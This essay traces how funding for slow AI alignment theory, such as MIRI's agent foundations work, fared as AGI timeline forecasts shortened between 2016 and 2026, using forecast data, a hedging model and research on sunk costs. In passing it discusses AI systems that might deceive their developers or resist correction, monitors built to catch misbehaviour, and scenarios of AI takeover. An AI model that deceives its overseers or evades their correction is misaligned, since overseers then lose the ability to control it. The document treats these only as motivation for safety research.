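# Why some long-horizon AI safety theory kept its funding as AI timelines shortened

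## Slow-payoff safety research, its funders and the changing forecasts

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Developers build a modern system by training a large network on examples and rewards, rather than writing out its behaviour by hand, and they keep whatever version scores well. That version may score well for reasons the developers did not want and cannot easily see. This becomes more worrying as systems become more capable, because people who can no longer check a system's work may also be unable to correct it. Many alignment researchers run experiments on today's models. Others work on mathematical theory that they expect to take many years, and they have kept doing so since about 2020 as forecasters came to expect powerful AI sooner.

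Some of the theory programmes closed in that period, others changed their content, and some received more money. The extra money is puzzling, because a programme that needs fifteen or twenty years looks like a poor investment if powerful AI is five years away. Funders may have kept such work deliberately, as a hedge that is useful only if AI arrives later than they expect. Or they may have kept it out of habit, because staff and contracts were already in place, or for reasons that had little to do with forecasts. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the research consists of, who paid for it, and what forecasters believed when the funders made their decisions.

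### What makes a line of research slow

Long-horizon research means work whose authors expect it to need many years of human effort before anyone can use it. It is slow partly because the steps have to be done in order. A theorist cannot prove that a self-modifying system will stay safe until somebody has defined "safe" for such a system, and that definition requires a workable description of a system that reasons about itself. A funder who expects advanced AI sooner than before therefore cannot make up the lost time just by paying for more mathematicians, since ten times as many would not finish ten times as fast. Adding people is more effective in testing current models, where ten teams can try ten monitoring methods at once.

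Long-horizon work also produces little that anyone can use before it is finished. An incomplete proof, for example, offers no protection, and for years a grant-maker may see only papers that few people can judge. Often the problem itself is not yet well stated. Researchers would like an AI system that accepts correction, for instance, but they have no agreed mathematical definition of accepting correction, and much of the early work goes into looking for one. Nobody can say with confidence how long that will take, so a researcher's estimate of fifteen years is a loose guess.

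Agent foundations best fits this description. It is the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed reasoning, and its researchers want results that hold for any powerful AI, however engineers build it. They ask, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. The best-known organization doing this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

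Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification. Engineers already verify some computer chips and small operating systems this way. To verify an AI system acting in the open world, they would also need a mathematical model of that world and a precise definition of harm, and nobody has yet produced either in a usable general form.

Learning theory and complexity theory deal with what a training process will produce and what anyone can feasibly compute or check about the result. Singular learning theory, for instance, relates the geometry of a model's loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) to what the model learns. This family is closest to current practice because many of its claims concern the kinds of neural networks companies already train, and researchers can test some of those claims on small models.

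Empirical safety researchers take an existing model and try to make it misbehave, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or build a monitor to catch misbehavior. They usually have a result within months, and a company can apply it to its next release. But a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next, which is a large part of why theorists want more general results.

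### Who pays

A small group of funders paid for most of the work that this history follows:

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money in periodic rounds, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
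- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants, often to individual researchers.
- ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government body that pays for high-risk research.
- The UK AI Security Institute, also part of the British government, tests advanced models and funds some outside research.
- Universities pay theorists' salaries, usually with help from national science agencies.

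Private grant-makers can change what they fund within a year or so. Government programmes and professorships tend to run for several years once funding is committed, so their funders could not have adjusted them every time the forecasts changed.

### What forecasters expected, and when

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will match or exceed human experts at most tasks, which many forecasters call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and it may be fast (months or less) or slow (years). A slow takeoff would give theorists some time to work with capable AI assistants even if AGI came early, so both the speed of takeoff and the date of AGI matter to long-horizon research. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, Eli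 Lifland calls takeoff at least as important to forecast as timelines, though it gets far less attention. Most of the usable record of forecasts is about timelines.

Until about 2020, published forecasts put high-level machine intelligence decades away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts whose median estimates were a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares results from a series of surveys that began in 2016. It defines the milestone as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers from 2016 gave a 50% chance by 2061. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave 2060. A small panel who had also taken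 the earlier survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people that could be chance. By these forecasts, a twenty-year research programme begun in 2016 was more likely than not to finish before the AI it was meant for arrived.

OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far more fluent than its predecessors, in mid-2020. Around that time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-wrote the AI Futures Project's forecasts, began giving much earlier dates in forecasts. In early 2020, Kokotajlo's answers implied a median near 2050. By November, Kokotajlo gave about even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. The AI Futures Project gives no reason for the change. The two milestones differ a little, but that seems unlikely to explain a twenty-year shift.

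Most AI researchers did not react this way. The 2022 edition of the survey put even odds at 2060, only one year earlier than the 2016 edition had. Whether a funder "followed the forecasts" between 2020 and 2022 therefore depends on whose forecasts are meant. Kokotajlo's writing gave grant-makers a reason to doubt twenty-year programmes, but those who trusted AI researchers in general had almost no reason to do so.

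The AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, was erratic in the same years. Commenters on the forum post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) recalled that the community date was 2032 in August 2020, was as late as 2047 by October 2021, and fell to 2036 in April 2022. One pointed out that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, enlarging the pool by a fifth, so part of the fall may reflect who was answering. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a write-up of a forecasting tournament, gives the Metaculus date as 2040 on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records on political questions, said 2060.

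Metaculus also has a question with an easier test, for "weak" AGI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives a date of January 2026 for that question, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. A common summary is that the Metaculus forecast fell from fifty years away in 2020 to about five at the end of 2024. The 2032 forecast does not fit that summary, and the fifty-year figure seems to depend heavily on the month and the question.

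AI researchers' forecasts also shortened after ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, and the combined forecast gave even odds of AI being able to do all tasks by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The date itself deserves little trust, because the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put even odds 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put them 34 years away. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116. But the organisers kept the main question the same in both surveys, so the thirteen-year shift is better evidence than the dates themselves. Some of the respondents' detailed forecasts have proved too slow. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth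 publishing in top mathematics journals, but in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

Kokotajlo's median forecast had reached 2027 by December 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, after AI progressed much faster on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than Lifland had expected. It then fell to 2038 by January 2024 and to 2032 by the end of that year.

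#### The shortening and lengthening of 2025

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, prompted another shortening of AI timelines in late 2024 and early 2025. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the heads of the leading companies were then talking of AGI in two to five years. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Many readers took it for a firm prediction, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since explained that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, while Lifland's was 2031.

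Forecasts then lengthened. Metaculus moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by the following January. Lifland moved from 2031 to January 2035, and Kokotajlo from 2028 to December 2030. According to Wiblin, developers had trained the reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and hoped that the skill would spread to messier work like organising an event, but through 2025 it mostly didn't. He also thought that more than two-thirds of the improvement had come from letting models think for longer, which costs money with every question, and that companies could not repeat that increase on the same scale because the world had too few chips.

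In July 2026 Wiblin withdrew much of that second argument in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of getting AI to complete a task had stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human doing it, even as the tasks grew. A funder who eased off short-timeline plans in late 2025 because of that argument would have relied on a claim that Wiblin largely withdrew within six months.

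#### The shortening of 2026

Timelines shortened again with the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that carry out whole programming projects from a short instruction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 impressed programmers in December 2025, and by April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Their median forecasts for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, which undid much of the previous year's lengthening. Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year over the first half of 2026.

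It helps to see how such dates arise. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, work from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *u*, an Automated Coder corresponds to *U*, and the doubling time is *D*, then

wait = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching an Automated Coder would then take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, the same calculation gives early 2030. Much of the evidence for the doubling time came from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and the authors suspect that such estimates tend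 to be too high.

The forecasts changed most sharply on 10 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They place this milestone at roughly the point where a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the change, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds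 that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several extrapolations in the post give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they are less independent than they seem. METR's estimate concerns one company, and other inputs are that company's own reports about its staff and its level of automation. The forecasters published in a hurry and allowed for modelling mistakes, though they thought it very unlikely that a mistake would overturn the main conclusion.

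Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued that progress will be slower, gives a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast debate published on 27 November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, produces systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil argued in 2025 that AI research depends on computing power for experiments and real-world data as well as on clever researchers, so automating the researchers alone would soon lead to a shortage of the other two. Wiblin also lists this among the open questions that keep timelines into the mid-2030s possible. But even on Erdil's median, work that starts in 2026 and needs twenty years would more likely than not come too late.

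| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Even odds by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | All tasks, better and cheaper | 2061 | Grace and colleagues |
| Early 2020 | Kokotajlo | AGI | about 2050 | AI Futures Project |
| November 2020 | Kokotajlo | "Point of no return" | about 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| 2022 | AI researchers | All tasks, better and cheaper | 2060 | Grace and colleagues |
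| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | All tasks, better and cheaper | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| Start of 2025 | Metaculus | AGI | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 | AI Futures Project |
| January 2026 | Metaculus | AGI | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | January 2035 | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | Lifland and colleagues |
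| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | Patel |

### What a funder could take from the record

For a funder of slow research, the chance that AI arrives very late matters more than the median forecast, and forecasters with similar medians can disagree widely about that chance. In August 2026 the three AI Futures Project forecasters had medians for an Automated Coder between November 2027 and January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would arrive by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland only by October 2070. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a programme that needed twenty years from that August had well under a 10% chance of finishing before the Automated Coder arrived. The chance was a little over 10% on Halstead's forecast and between 10% and 50% on Lifland's. So a funder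 who shared Lifland's view could expect AI around 2030 and still have a sensible reason to pay for some twenty-year work, at least until the November revision.

From 2020 to 2024 the main forecasts mostly shortened, so a cut to theory in those years could have been a response to them or to something else that changed over the same period, such as the arrival of language models that made experiments easy. In 2025 the forecasts lengthened, which offers a way to check whether funding followed them. If it did, support for long-horizon work should have recovered a little in late 2025 and early 2026 and then weakened as 2026 went on.

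This check is weak in one direction, because a funder who followed forecasts might still have left the theory budget alone when timelines lengthened. For most forecasters the lengthening was only two or three years, and it lasted less than a year, about as long as some grant rounds take. Moving the AGI forecast from 2031 to 2033 makes little difference to a programme that needs until 2045. If a funder decided to increase the budget later in 2026, that would be harder to explain as following forecasts, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wiblin were all shortening theirs by then.

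## How a deliberate hedge differs from institutional inertia

A funder that hedges does not have to cut slow research when AI timelines shorten, and may even pay for more if its budget is growing fast enough. So a programme's survival, or a larger grant to it, is weak evidence of the funder's reasons unless one knows roughly how much slow research a hedging funder would have paid for. A simple model gives a rough idea of that amount.

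### How much slow work a hedge would include

Suppose a field has a budget *B* and two ways to spend it. Slow work helps only if AI arrives late, and fast work helps only if AI arrives early. The probability of a long timeline, in which AI arrives after the slow work is finished, is *p*. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, which the model treats as logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt (2015) justifies this choice in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* by arguing that when nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, raising spending from $1 million to $10 million is about as likely to solve it as raising spending from $10 million to $100 million.

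The leverage of a kind of work is the benefit of such a doubling in the world where the work is useful. Call it *a* for slow work and *b* for fast work. If a share *s* of the budget goes to slow work, the expected benefit is

*p* × *a* × ln(*sB*) + (1 − *p*) × *b* × ln((1 − *s*)*B*).

An extra dollar adds *pa*/(*sB*) if it goes to slow work and (1 − *p*)*b*/((1 − *s*)*B*) if it goes to fast work. If one of these were larger, the funder could do better by moving money towards it. At the best division they are therefore equal, which gives

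*s* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The share for slow work is the probability of a long timeline times the leverage of slow work in that case, divided by the sum of the corresponding products for long and short timelines. This share doesn't depend on the size of the budget. If leverage is equal in both cases, the share equals the probability of a long timeline.

If that probability falls from 60% to 20%, the share for slow work should fall from 60% to 20% too. But if the budget has meanwhile grown from $20 million to $100 million, spending on slow work rises from $12 million to $20 million. Such growth is plausible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites a rough estimate that funding in effective altruism, the movement behind much of the private money for AI safety, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate, a budget grows fivefold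 in about five years.

The growth has to be large, though. In the example, any budget below $60 million would have left less money for slow work than before. The 20% figure is also generous for a twenty-year programme, since Kokotajlo's August forecast implied well under 10%. At 5%, the total budget would have to reach $240 million a year to keep slow work at $12 million.

The result also depends on the assumptions about leverage and returns. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithm does "quite a bit of work" in models of this kind, and that proves true here:

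| Assumption | Slow work at 60% chance, $20M budget | Slow work at 20% chance, $100M budget |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, equal leverage | $12M (60%) | $20M (20%) |
| Slow work has twice the leverage | $15M (75%) | $33M (33%) |
| Slow work has half the leverage | $9M (43%) | $11M (11%) |
| Square-root returns, equal leverage | $14M (69%) | $6M (6%) |

The last row assumes square-root returns, which diminish more slowly, so four times the money buys twice the benefit. The best split then concentrates spending on the likelier scenario, and slow work loses more than half its money even though the field has five times as much to spend. A funder who expected square-root returns and still increased its theory budget would not have been hedging well. Since nobody has measured the returns to AI safety research, a rising theory budget is at best consistent with a hedge.

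### Small teams and groups that cannot be restarted

The logarithm also makes the loss from spending nothing infinite, so a funder who followed the formula could never close slow work down, however unlikely a long timeline became. This problem disappears if the benefit of spending *x* grows with ln(1 + *x*/*k*), where *k* is the scale at which returns start to diminish noticeably, say $5 million. With equal leverage, a field with $20 million should then drop slow work once the chance of a long timeline falls below about 17%. A field with $100 million should keep some until the chance falls below about 5%, because it has already used up the best opportunities in fast work. Closing a theory programme can therefore be part of a sensible allocation, particularly when money is scarce.

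Because a research team has a minimum useful size, spending on it changes in jumps. Suppose a theory group needs $3 million a year to be worth funding, but the original formula allows it $2 million. The funder has to choose between paying $3 million and paying nothing. As forecast timelines shorten, spending might stay at $3 million for several years and then drop to zero. To an outsider this would look like inertia followed by a sudden loss of faith, though the funder could have been making the best available choice throughout.

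Some slow work is also hard to restart. When a group of mathematicians disperses, its members take with them much of what they knew about which approaches had failed. For example, if keeping a group costs $2 million a year and a year of its work is worth $1.5 million on the current forecast, the funder loses $500,000 by keeping it for another year. But if rebuilding the group would cost $5 million, closing it is worse on average when there is more than a 10% chance that forecasts will lengthen enough within the year for the funder to want it back.

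AI timeline forecasts sometimes lengthen, as they did in 2025, which is a reasonable argument for continuing some long-horizon work. But it would take a much larger reversal to justify a twenty-year programme.

The cost of rebuilding a group is easy to confuse with what has already been invested in it. A grant-maker who points out that a group took ten years to build may mean that it would be expensive to replace, which is a good reason to keep it. They may instead mean that closing it would waste those ten years, but that time is gone either way, so it isn't a reason to keep the group.

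### Whether slow work should start now

The model treats one year's budget as all the money there will ever be. But if AI arrives late, other people will have decades to work on the problem, and they will probably understand it better. The philosopher Toby Ord called the earlier researchers' disadvantage nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later find that another risk was more serious, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

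Ord cited expert forecasts that gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. Because that left 25 to 35 years, he thought most of the technical research could wait. He preferred to spend the next decade working out which problems mattered, improving people's skills and recruiting more people. An hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of labour later.

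This weakens the idea that long timelines automatically favour theory. Only one of Ord's considerations, serial depth, clearly supports starting specific technical research early for its own sake. It applies to research whose steps have to be done in order, as in agent foundations. But Ord was least certain of this consideration, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. He allowed that early research might also give a subject academic credibility or help show whether a risk was real. A funder who backed theory with a twenty-year horizon in 2014 must either have given serial depth much more weight than Ord did or have been paying partly to grow a field.

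Cotton-Barratt took up the question a year later and divided the future into AI that comes "soon", within twenty years, and AI that comes "later", in the five decades after that. The value of a little extra work on either problem is

probability of facing the problem × relevance of work done now ÷ total resources the problem will ever receive.

The division by total resources comes from the logarithm. The share formula above follows from this expression because it gives the split at which extra money is worth the same on both problems.

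Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so the model valued extra work on early AI about three times as highly as extra work on later AI. A second model, which counted only how work today attracts more work in the future, favored the later problem by a factor of about 1.5. Individual estimates of the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and the low end was enough to reverse the first model's result. Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early AI, and suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for the different scenarios.

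I doubt that Cotton-Barratt's argument can be reversed to defend slow theory, even though forecasts have changed. Early AI was the unlikely and neglected scenario in 2015, but by 2026 many forecasters considered late AI the unlikely one.

The argument for hedging against early AI does not carry over to late AI, because more resources will be available if AI arrives late. In Cotton-Barratt's model, early AI was neglected largely because so few years remained to work on it. If AI arrives late, there will be plenty of time and researchers. A defender of slow theory therefore has to explain why the work cannot wait. The reason has to be something like the need to do its steps one after another, or the risk of losing the few people who can do it.

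Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) makes a more recent argument for giving weight to later dates. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each one is. The note argues that longer timelines give the field time to grow and to understand the problem, and that the benefit of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would otherwise be. These points answer the common claim that short timelines offer the most leverage because fewer people prepare for them and the risk of a takeover is higher. The note raises more concern about a small group seizing power in the 2027 scenario, and predicts that authoritarian governments would have more influence in the 2045 scenario.

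Two of the authors made separate estimates of this. They rated the value of a future without a takeover 29% and 54% higher for AI in 2035 than for AI in 2027, and 93% and 58% higher than for AI in 2045. They conclude that experienced people who can start work at once should probably concentrate on short timelines. They think funders who want to prevent a takeover should focus closer to 2035, since large sums are easier to spend well when there is time to build organisations. The authors treat all of this as tentative and say that estimates made on a different day could easily have favoured the short timeline.

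The argument gives limited support to twenty-year theory programmes. The note came out less than ten years before 2035, so a twenty-year programme starting then would finish too late. The 2045 scenario leaves almost enough time, but both authors thought preventing a takeover was worth least, or very nearly least, in that scenario. The differences in leverage between timelines are also modest compared with the changes in their probability. If slow work had 1.3 to 1.5 times the leverage of fast work, a 20% chance of a long timeline would justify a share of about 25 to 27%. Forethought does point out that postponing work for long timelines can have drawbacks, so the case for a particular programme depends on whether it needs to start early.

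### Habit and past spending

In the study of organisations, an organisation is inert if it reorganises much more slowly than the conditions around it change. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that organisations survive by acting reliably and by being able to account for what they do. Both require an organisation to keep the same structure year after year, so selection favours organisations that are hard to change. A grant-maker that reconsidered its priorities every two years would easily have kept up with the forecasts of 2016, but would have been inert in 2026, when some forecasts moved by a year or more within months.

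Institutional inertia is not necessarily a fault, since few mathematicians would join a fifteen-year programme if its funder reconsidered it every quarter. But funding that continued through inertia would depend on staff, procedures and stated goals, so an observer could not infer the funder's view of long timelines from the continued funding.

Sunk commitment is a different mechanism. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, define the sunk cost effect as a greater tendency to continue something after investing money, effort or time in it. In one experiment, they asked students to imagine running an airline company and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar. A competitor had just started selling a faster and cheaper one. Some students read that the company had already invested $10 million and the project was 90% complete, and 41 of 48 chose to spend the last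 tenth of the money on finishing it. Others read that an employee had proposed spending the company's last $1 million of research funds on starting such a plane, and only 10 of 60 agreed.

The comparison is imperfect, because people may want to continue a project that is 90% complete partly because it is nearly finished, and not only because of the money already spent. Few long-horizon theory programmes are anywhere near that stage, so their funders could feel less pressure to continue.

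Arkes and Blumer also found the sunk-cost effect with real money, though it did not last. They sold theatre season tickets to 60 buyers, randomly charging each full price or one of two discounted prices, and later excluded six who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly. A season ticket is a much smaller commitment than a research institute, but the fading effect makes it harder to assume that money spent in 2015 still influenced a grant in 2025.

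Personal responsibility is supposed to make people still more reluctant to stop. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, had participants play a company executive who gave $10 million to one of two product programmes and, after seeing five years of results, divided another $20 million between them. Participants gave the failing programme far more if they had chosen it themselves than if somebody else had. This result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, repeated the study with 365 participants, who instead put more money into the more promising programme. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result.

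Other experiments suggest that sunk costs affect a minority of decisions. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) let people earn a lottery ticket by working, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse ticket, and about a third of that effect came from people's general attachment to things they own. It is reasonable to suspect sunk costs when a funder renews a disappointing programme, but the evidence is too weak to make them the default explanation.

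### What to look for in the record

A hedge is a plan, so the best evidence for one is a rationale that the funder wrote before the forecasts changed. Ideally it would name the scenario in which the work would be useful, give a probability, and say what would lead the funder to stop. An explanation written afterwards is much weaker evidence, because anyone defending an old grant could borrow the language of hedging, which has long been available to AI safety funders. For example, *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a balanced portfolio needs to devote resources to different timelines. But many funders publish only a sentence or two about each grant, so a missing rationale is weak evidence that no plan existed.

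A hedging funder should also give slow work a larger share of its safety budget when it thinks long timelines have become more likely, and a smaller share when it thinks they have become less likely. Checking this requires figures for the whole safety budget, because spending on slow work can rise while its share falls. It also requires a change in forecasts large enough to have a visible effect on the share. If the funder's estimate of the chance of a long timeline went from 20% to 25%, the share should rise by five percentage points, and a single large grant to other work could hide that.

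First-time grants are more useful than renewals for distinguishing a deliberate hedge from inertia. Inertia and sunk commitment can both explain why a funder renews a grant it has made for ten years, but they don't easily explain why a funder with no history in the area starts paying for it, or why an existing funder backs a new group. The evidence is less clear when the new group consists of people from an old one, since the funder may be continuing a relationship under another name.

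Finally, a hedger should be willing to stop when stopping would do little harm. Cancelling a contract halfway through wastes preparation and harms people who relied on it, so letting it run is little evidence either way. The end of a grant, the departure of a research leader or a planned review is a better test. So is a change of grant officer, because the new one did not make the original decision. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation and found conditional support for the idea that separating the first decision from later ones reduces escalation. If a new officer reviews a programme afresh and keeps funding it, sunk commitment becomes a less likely explanation, though procedural inertia remains possible.

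Several other causes can produce the same funding records as a deliberate hedge. Contracts are the simplest. A five-year grant made in 2021 runs until 2026 regardless of how forecasts change, and the funder's view becomes visible only when the grant expires.

Disagreement among funders about timelines can keep slow work going even if no one is hedging across the whole field. Suppose two funders have $50 million each, and one gives a long timeline a 5% chance while the other gives it 35%. If each divides its own money by its own forecast, slow work receives $2.5 million from one and $17.5 million from the other. The total is $20 million, the same as a single hedger with $100 million and a 20% forecast would spend. If they instead respond to each other's spending, the sceptical funder gives nothing because it thinks slow work already has more than enough, while the other gives $35 million to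 bring the field to the share it thinks right. The field then spends more on slow work than the funders' average forecast would justify, although neither funder has been careless. Field-wide totals therefore cannot show whether anyone was hedging without a breakdown of who paid.

Conversely, a programme may shrink because its main supporter ran out of money, as happened to many grantees when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Such a cut could coincide with shorter timelines but be unrelated to them.

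The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is a changed theory of how the work helps. Researchers may find a use for their mathematics in current models, or argue that AI systems will finish what humans begin. A funder that accepts such an argument no longer regards the programme as slow work, so it doesn't see shorter timelines as a reason to cut it. This explanation is more convincing if the research itself has changed, with new experiments, different staff or earlier deadlines. If the group is proving the same kinds of theorems as before and only the grant application is different, inertia could still explain the funding.

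## 2013–2020: Agent foundations as a bet on having time

In early 2013 MIRI changed its name from the Singularity Institute and made mathematics its main work. Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped found it in 2000, and since about 2006 it had mostly done outreach, including an annual conference. Human-level AI seemed decades away, so a slow research programme was not obviously too slow, but MIRI's stated reasons for the change had little to do with when such AI would arrive.

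### Why MIRI chose mathematics

MIRI cut its outreach because groups at Oxford and Cambridge had started doing the same thing with more prestige (MIRI 2013). It could have put more into strategy research, on questions such as how AI might develop, but few people could do that well. Mathematics was easier to give to newcomers, because a mathematician could quickly understand a precisely stated problem and might work on it out of curiosity, without worrying about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it.

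MIRI started cheaply. Its *2013 in Review* reports that five workshops that year brought in 35 researchers, mostly graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time staff.

Yudkowsky made a more ambitious case for the work. In the transcript of an October 2013 meeting (MIRI, 2013), he argued that developers would have to design an AI system for safety from the start, because he knew of no technique for making an arbitrary powerful system safe afterwards. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, thought that nobody else would begin the technical work and that hard technical problems would attract unusually able people.

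The other participants were sceptical. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, doubted that approaches based on logic would scale to human-level AI. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, did not see why safety had to shape even the lowest-level components, such as vision. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, thought the hardest problems, if they turned out to matter, would be best solved later with the help of advanced AI tools. In MIRI's (2014) summary, Yudkowsky answers that development might be too fast by then, and that an AI able to help might not be safe to use.

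Yudkowsky wanted to start early because he feared that time would run short at the end. He was not predicting that AI would come late, but the programme was in practice a bet on having time, since it could succeed only if enough years remained for the theory to mature.

### What the theory had to supply

MIRI set out its research agenda in December 2014 and later renamed it to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers want to correct it. Most of the problems they thought people could already work on concerned the first question.

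Soares and Fallenstein compared the missing theory of general intelligence to the theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. Nobody could run that search in full, but it let programmers see what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable description of general intelligence, so that developers could explain why a system should stay safe outside the tests it had passed.

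Agent foundations researchers chose problems that people could make progress on right away and that ordinary AI research would probably neglect. They left out program verification, for example, because it already had an active community. They also looked for work that people could not safely delegate to AI. An AI system that was good at engineering could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor, but developers could not rely on a system to design safeguards against deception if it had reasons to deceive them.

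The authors expected the theory, once finished, to help whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or a hundred. This doesn't imply that anyone could finish it in ten years. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director, did set one date in 2015, when he adopted the "very ambitious" goal of a fully "naturalized" AIXI by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it acts on. A naturalized version would be part of that world. MIRI had published parts of such a theory by 2020, but not the whole.

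### Why a reasoner cannot simply trust its successor

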